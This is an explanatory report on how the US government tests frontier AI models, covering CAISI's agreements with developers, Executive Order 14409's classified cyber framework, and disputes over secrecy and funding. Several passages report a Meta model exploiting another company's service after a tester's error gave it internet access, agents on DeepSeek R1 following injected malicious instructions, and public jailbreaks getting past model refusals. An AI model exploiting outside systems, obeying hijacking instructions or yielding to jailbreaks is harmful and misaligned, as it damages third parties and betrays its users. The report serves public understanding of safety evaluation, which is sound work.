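# Federal Testing of AI Models in the United States: Bilateral Agreements or One National Framework

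## What government testing of AI models is and what is being compared

The US federal government, alone or with partners, tests advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the product team examines a model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

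Since 2024 the Commerce Department has gained access to these models mainly through bilateral testing agreements. These are voluntary agreements between one developer and one government body that set the terms of access and testing. The alternative in most policy debates is a unified national framework, in which one set of federal criteria, procedures and responsible bodies applies to every developer in scope.

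### What testers do with a model

Testers usually start by measuring dangerous capabilities. A fairly typical example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) that the company Scale AI developed with the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that someone who learns how to synthesise a protein, for example, can use the same process to make a useful product or a harmful one. The government wants to know about uplift, which is how much a model helps a person beyond what they already know. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and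 the best reached about 67%. Accuracy is a proxy for uplift here, since measuring uplift directly would mean comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't.

Testers also probe safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a model to prevent misuse. Scale's researchers found that, contrary to their expectations, models did not refuse more often when a question's risk was high and its benefit low. Models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged themselves as potentially dual-use, and their severity ratings differed widely from the experts' ratings.

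Capability and safeguards need separate tests, because a model that refuses every dangerous question may still have dangerous knowledge that people can reach by getting around the refusals. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, said when it announced new agreements in May 2026 that developers therefore often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

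The findings then go to the developer, which may fix any problems, and to officials, who learn what the model can do. The findings are not necessarily made public.

Developers can train a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or not, which makes a high score weak evidence of the model's ability. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company held back DualChem's data for this reason. Building harder tests also costs money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, on a request to build a tougher cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

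Even a good test does not determine whether a model should go on sale. Someone has to set a threshold and weigh the legitimate uses of the same chemistry before a 67% on DualChem can justify a delay. Fenkell thinks government must make that policy decision. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where a single federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards.

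CAISI has only the first part of that job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days earlier, but its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer.

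### The federal bodies involved

Seven bodies appear repeatedly in the cases from 2024 to 2026. Several got their current roles from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and negotiates with developers. It sits in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), receives $10 million a year, and had no permanent head in November 2026. By late October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
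- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and its director decides which models exceed the 2026 order's classified threshold of cyber capability.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and shares in designing the order's testing framework.
- The Treasury shares in that design too, and leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI can help to find.
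- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy and advises the NSA on which models to designate.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy works under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whom the NSA's director must also consult.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, runs export controls, which can restrict who may receive a model.

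The order mentions NIST, in a consulting role, and never mentions CAISI.

### Five choices inside two words

A government that sets up testing makes at least five choices, which it can combine in almost any way, so testing systems don't fall on a single scale from "bilateral" to "unified."

One difference is whether participation is voluntary or binding. A voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out, a risk that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises about the June order. A binding scheme may still be narrow, since the government can require a company to report its test results without restricting what it releases.

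Another choice is whether each developer negotiates its own terms or all developers have the same ones. Strictly speaking, the word "bilateral" refers only to this choice. Separate agreements can still cover all the major developers. The 2024 agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, but by May 2026 all five major American developers had one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

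The criteria can be public or secret. Withholding the questions protects a test from developers who might train on them, but if the threshold is withheld, outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a related complaint that the June order has no established criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a powerful model before general release, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies.

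Authority over testing may rest with one body or several. An objection in the same critique is that the order lets one group both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside check. Spreading authority can also cause problems. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials resented the National Cyber Director's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

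The last point of comparison is whether testing rests on executive action or on statute. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and as of May 2026 Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it.

The June order shows that a unified framework can lack published, enforceable rules. It sets one process and one threshold for every developer, but it also describes the framework as voluntary, classifies the benchmarking, and rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date.

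CAISI published assessments of models while it worked through bilateral agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements had no provision for public transparency, so CAISI published by its own practice. This made publication easy to stop, and in June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, told the centre to do so.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing, 2023 to 2025

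The federal government did once impose equal and binding terms, on the narrow matter of reporting. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and its text is in the Federal Register (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from every company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that could endanger security. Companies had to report on:

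- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance for red-team tests within 270 days. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

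Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

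A threshold of this kind is practical because a company can estimate the operations before training and know early whether the duty applies. But computing power tracks danger only loosely. The drafters partly allowed for this by setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. The 2026 order is based on cyber capability itself, which is closer to what officials worry about but harder for a developer to predict.

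The reporting duty required companies to hand over the results of their own tests, but they did not need permission to release a model.

The government also began to test models itself alongside the duty. In the same week as the order, the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop testing standards and evaluate the most advanced models. A year later, the department had formed a research consortium of about 280 members, reached agreements with leading AI companies, and completed a first pre-deployment test.

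Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the White House (2025) notified Congress that March. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days afterwards. The revocation ended the binding direction to collect reports, but the institute and its voluntary partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

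The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Some of the tasks listed for the centre were familiar, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement put new emphasis on assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

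How much the renaming changed is open to dispute. Carvao (2025) read it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2026 that the core function had stayed largely the same. These views are compatible, because Carvao was writing about priorities and there is little sign of change in the list of dangers that CAISI tests for.

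The administration set out its own testing policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI was to carry out those evaluations in partnership with the developers. The plan, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe, also gave CAISI the more political task of researching whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and of publishing the results "as appropriate".

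None of this restored a duty on companies. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government bodies. Steptoe notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations. Steptoe thought the evaluations might eventually lead to some, however, because the plan also directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

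In December 2025, Trump used the language of a single national framework in Executive Order 14365, which ties the revocation to Executive Order 14179. The order targeted state regulation, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the administration recommended a unified federal approach to Congress in March 2026. At the start of 2026, CAISI had instructions to test frontier models and agreements with two developers, but it could not require any other developer to provide a model.

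## Testing agreements between the Commerce Department and individual developers

### The 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commerce Department announced its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do, usually without a legal commitment. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described both as non-binding, so the government would probably have had no legal remedy if either company had stopped supplying models.

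According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute that later became CAISI would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the U.S. institute's director, called the agreements "just the start".

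The companies would benefit from testing by a government that employs specialists in weapons and intelligence, whom private firms find hard to hire. They were also under political pressure. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California's legislators might vote that same week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. A company that already submits to voluntary testing can argue that such a bill is unnecessary, though there is no direct evidence that this motivated either company.

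### Renegotiation and three new signatories

NIST presented the 2024 tests as building on President Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration. The partnerships continued after the order ended, but their terms changed. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

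CAISI did not say which clauses had changed, but while NIST had written about "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" in 2024, CAISI wrote mostly about national security in 2026. It said one purpose of the agreements was to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". By that description, part of the testers' job is to tell officials how far ahead American models are. CAISI also said it had drafted the agreements flexibly so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI.

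CAISI's announcement did not mention the British institute, which had a prominent role in 2024, but cooperation with Britain has continued separately in at least one case. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both governments' institutes to test the company's frontier models and assess their safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that good tests help the company understand whether its systems "are working as intended" and stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks and other criminal misuse.

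The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea, and that it was unclear how a mandatory review would interact with the voluntary agreements. In both 2024 and 2026, developers joined a voluntary scheme while politicians discussed a binding one. The negotiations presumably began well before that week's news, so the timing doesn't show that the prospect of a mandatory review led to the agreements.

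Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with the Commerce Department while in open conflict with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. A testing agreement can apparently continue through such a dispute, but it did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon.

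### Meta and open-weight models

Meta was not among the five major developers that Tom's Hardware counted in May. Seven weeks later, Kuo (2026) reported in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* that Meta was still the only major American developer without a formal agreement, and that its policy team was in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. The White House was pressing the company to join, which Hale (2026) also reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. As of early November 2026, there was no public indication that Meta had signed.

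Meta is a difficult case partly because it has released models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that officials told developers in August that the administration's planned voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. That framework is separate from CAISI's agreements, but Meta could reasonably ask why CAISI should test models that the framework would exempt.

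The case for testing before release is arguably strongest for open-weight models. People who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a company finds a serious problem in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can still restrict access or add a filter after release.

Meta uses private outside testers, and in August 2026 it disclosed an accident during a cybersecurity evaluation by one of them, Irregular. Irregular's configuration error gave one of Meta's models access to the internet, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Government testers face this risk too, especially when they run cyber tests on models with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

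### One test from start to finish

CAISI has described its tests only in general terms, but the descriptions are enough to reconstruct the usual sequence.

First, the developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. Testers can do a lot through an interface that lets them send prompts to the model on the company's own servers, although they then depend on the company for speed and reliability. With this kind of access, the developer need not hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

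Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose the public version answers 5 out of 100 dangerous chemistry questions correctly and the version without safeguards answers 70. The 70 is a rough estimate of what an attacker could get by completely defeating the public version's refusals. The difference shows how much of the protection depends on those refusals. Testers can then attack the public version to find out how much skill and time it takes to defeat the refusals.

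Other agencies contribute through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. NIST's expertise is in measurement, so it needs specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a nuclear material is correct, and whether it would help an attacker who already has textbooks and search engines.

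Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous sometimes requires classified information. Officials cannot type that information into a company's ordinary chat interface, or explain there why an answer is dangerously accurate, so the 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. This probably makes the tests more realistic, but it also makes the findings harder to act on, because a developer's engineers can use a classified finding only if they have security clearances or if officials can write an unclassified version.

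When the developer receives the findings, it decides whether to retrain the model, strengthen a filter, delay the launch or do nothing. CAISI describes the intended result only as "voluntary product improvements".

The agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release. If testers found a serious problem the day before a launch, they could warn the developer and alert other agencies, but the government could force the developer to act only under a separate legal power, such as export controls. The warning would still put some pressure on the developer, because a company that ignored it would struggle to defend that decision in public, and perhaps in court, if the model later caused the harm the testers had described.

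The agreements also cover assessment after release. Developers update their models, users find new ways around safeguards, and programmers connect models to tools that the original testers did not have. A pre-deployment result applies only to the version and tools tested, and it can go out of date within weeks.

The department has announced the agreements in summary and has not published the memoranda themselves. The summaries leave out several terms that largely determine how much a test is worth:

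- which models count as "major", and whether a cheaper variant or a substantial update would qualify;
- how many days testers have before the planned release;
- whether they can see the developer's own test results and the model's full reasoning;
- who may publish the findings, and whether the developer can object;
- how either party can end the agreement.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether all five developers accepted the same terms. One company might give CAISI two weeks with an unrestricted model while another gives it two days with the public version, and CAISI could accurately call both pre-deployment evaluations.

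### The evaluations that reached the public

The American and British institutes jointly published the first results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested before its release in October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models. They also tested its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In most cases the jailbreaks worked, and the model gave answers it should have withheld.

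A month later, the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. The American testers assessed its cyber abilities with 40 publicly available challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, purpose-built system. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). A difference of four on a test of this size is weak evidence of a general advantage. The cryptography results are more informative, because o1 solved three challenges that none of the comparison models had solved.

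Both reports came out a few weeks after the models, so customers could not use the reports on the day of release. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. The models are long out of date, but the reports show that a government body can describe its methods and results for a named American model without revealing the developer's secrets.

In 2025 the centre also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on product security. Government testers looked for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and reported them so the companies could fix them. Voluntary agreements suit this work well because the company and the government both want weaknesses fixed before anyone else finds them.

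CAISI did not need an agreement to test DeepSeek's models because the Chinese developer publishes their weights. Its September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model did better on almost all of them. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

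These comparisons warrant some caution because the administration had told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems, and CAISI depends on the goodwill of the American companies whose models came out ahead. However, other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and check much of the work, which they cannot do when CAISI tests an unreleased American model.

By May 2026, CAISI had published reports on only a small fraction of its more than 40 evaluations. For most of the others, the public doesn't know which model CAISI tested, what it found, how long the work took or whether the developer changed anything. The number of evaluations is therefore decent evidence that CAISI was busy and that developers were cooperating, but very weak evidence that the tests made any model safer.

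Even this limited publication ended after administration officials told CAISI in June to stop. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to ABC News. The centre has since issued guidance, including a document that NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, so ABC's statement that it stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. Such guidance may help developers avoid accidents like the one at Irregular, but it doesn't include the assessments of particular models that a customer or legislator would want from a government tester.

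### The argument over confidentiality

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that the early agreements lacked public transparency and did not include every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements largely fixed the gap in coverage, with Meta as the obvious exception. They did little about transparency, since CAISI did not announce any requirement to publish.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The current arrangements require roughly that kind of faith, because the public can learn that a test took place but usually has to trust the developer and the government about the result.

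The case for confidentiality is serious, however. Developers are showing the government products that competitors would like to know about, sometimes months before launch. A detailed report on a successful jailbreak could help attackers, and publishing test questions could spoil them for later models. The agreements are also voluntary, so if CAISI published embarrassing results without a developer's consent, that developer might send its next model late or not at all.

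The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that, under the June executive order, storing sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. Companies that take part may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. A developer could reasonably ask for strict limits on who sees the answers.

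These arguments justify withholding prompts, jailbreaks and technical details, and probably also publishing nothing until a model is on sale. They don't justify permanent silence about whether a test took place, what areas it covered or how the model compared with earlier ones. The two reports from 2024 included that information, and both companies kept working with the government afterwards. The hardest case is when a test finds a serious flaw in a released model and the developer chooses not to fix it. Publishing the finding might endanger people and wreck the relationship with the developer, but withholding it would leave customers unaware of the risk.

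Technical methods might ease part of the problem. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that CAISI worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, in March 2026 on evaluating models while preserving confidentiality. Such methods are meant to let a tester run private questions on a private model without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the questions. Someone would still have to decide how much of the result to publish.

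### Money, staff and computing power

Published figures for CAISI's budget conflict. ABC News reports $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a commentary that Delo published in Slovene, give $15 million for the American centre and nearly $90 million for the British one, a ratio of about one to six. Neither account names a budget document as its source. The figures may cover different years, or one account may include money that the other leaves out.

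On either account, Britain spends roughly six to eight times as much on its institute, though it has far fewer models of its own to test. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain.

These sums are small for the work involved. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted for unpublished software flaws, a benchmark built from 50 of them would cost between $2.5 million and $5 million, a quarter to a half of a $10 million budget. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, so its budget understates what the government as a whole can put into a test. But those specialists have other jobs and may not be available when a developer offers a model at short notice.

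CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity for the job, but he was out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July, three months after his selection (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and ABC News reports other departures.

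The Burns case points to a recruiting problem that more money would not solve. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. If a past job at one developer can end a government appointment within a week, others with the same background will probably hesitate to apply. A tester who holds equity in a developer does have a conflict of interest and should not judge its models or those of its rivals, but Burns had already dealt with the most obvious part of that conflict by giving up his shares.

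Control over the centre's staff has been moving towards the White House. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

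The centre's formal relationship with developers has not changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research. But a developer now has to consider who else might see its results. Critics of the new arrangement fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Its defenders think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, which would leave the centre with more money but less freedom to report bad news. That would be an odd result for the companies too. OpenAI, for one, had asked policymakers by August to give the centre more money and support.

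Congress could settle some of this by statute. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Computing power also limits testing. Lee and Hedlin ask whether some government body should have enough to run its own tests, given that the White House seems to expect developers to do most of the testing. Tests need more computing power as models become more capable. A model can finish a chemistry quiz in minutes, but an agent may work for hours on a realistic cyber test, and testers have to repeat the test many times because the same agent can fail once and succeed the next time. The developer controls how many attempts testers get if the model runs on its servers. To run an open-weight model or a classified test on government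 machines, testers have to find the computing power themselves.

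## Executive Order 14409 and the classified framework for cyber testing

The Commerce Department's agreements let officials examine a model but give them no say in who else gets early access. In June 2026 President Trump created a second route to testing that does address early access, and he gave the central role to the NSA rather than CAISI.

### The May draft and the June order

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May 2026 but declined. The signed order allows a maximum of 30 days for testing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, officials had previously considered a 90-day review. One clear objection to 90 days is that a developer releasing several major models a year would have had to hold one back for three months while developers outside the scheme kept releasing theirs.

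Officials kept working on the text after the cancelled signing. A list of records that the government later produced in a lawsuit includes a seven-page draft dated 24 May. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article summarising the list on the small news site Bot Mutiny, notes that the draft includes discussion of legal authorities between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel. The latter is the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Officials were apparently still discussing what the president had the power to order nine days before he signed. The government has withheld the draft, so outsiders can't compare it with the final text.

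Trump signed the scaled-back order on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service saw it as a continuation of the administration's approach, which relies on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. It also saw a continued shift from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into models, towards protecting systems from external threats such as cyberattacks.

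### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

Their first job was to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order has no examples of tasks, but the benchmark would probably test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and get from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

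The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its own model performed without learning the threshold.

The order is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. In the Federal Register text, the agencies "determine the threshold", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who applies it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as having the director do both, which is probably how it works in practice, since his agency has the classified expertise.

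Under the voluntary framework, a developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The NSA can't easily score an unreleased model that nobody has given it, so the list of covered unreleased models depends mostly on which companies come forward, even if the threshold is the same for everyone.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and the order leaves the details to the framework.

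The 30-day review window ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Many accounts get this wrong. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, for example, describes developers as being asked to submit models 30 days before releasing them, which most readers would take to mean public release. If a developer wants to give a model to 20 banks and utilities on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September. General release might follow a week after the partners start work, or three months after, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. The government could therefore have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does. It could also have it for much less, since 30 days is a maximum and a three-day review would comply with the order. If a developer plans no partner stage, the order provides no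 date from which to count back.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get help accessing cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders benefit from having it first. For example, a bank's security team might use the model to find a flaw in widely used payment software and report it to the clearinghouse that the order also creates, which is meant to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The flaw should then be fixed before attackers get the model.

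This works only if people install the patch in time. A large bank may do so within days, but a rural hospital with one IT technician may take months, so the head start may protect the organisations that need it least. The clearinghouse also had no obvious source of money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

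Under its final clause, Section 3 may not be read to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release its model over the NSA's objections, without violating the order. A general provision at the end of the order also denies everyone a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA wrongly designated its model, or a hospital that thinks it should have been a trusted partner, cannot sue under the order.

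### An unpublished rulebook

Officials negotiated with the industry through the summer. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of such talks at the start of July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The finished document is dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. The White House confirmed on 3 August that it was complete and went over it with companies the next day. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

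Outsiders know of the contents mainly from people who were briefed on those meetings. They told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered frontier model has to be closed-source (its weights are not public), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. Semafor cites Politico's sources as saying that the vetting would apply only to American developers' top products and would exempt cheaper software.

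If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order because it exempts open-weight models. Section 3 of the order has no such exception, and its only stated test is cyber capability. The exemption makes practical sense because a developer can't widen access in steps once anyone can download the weights. But a capable model is useful to an attacker whether it is open or closed. Chinese models also fall outside the framework, though it's hard to see how a voluntary American scheme could have included them.

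The White House shared the framework's text only with the companies involved. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that there was no plan to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. In June the government had also halted CAISI's own reports on the older tests. The halt was to last while officials implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

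More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, complained that people outside the process would not know the criteria, the companies or the trusted partners. Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics worried Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race".

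Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the competitive argument at more length and noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it and may be able to prepare for the tests, while a company that hasn't read it can't tell whether its next model will be covered. This matters a lot for a company approaching the frontier with a closed model and for businesses that compete with a trusted partner. I expect it to matter less for most small developers, whose models are nowhere near the reported definition, and open-weight developers aren't subject to the delay at all.

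### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on 1 September. The organisation's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), lists the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices as defendants.

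The first batch of records arrived within two weeks, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the conversation. The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

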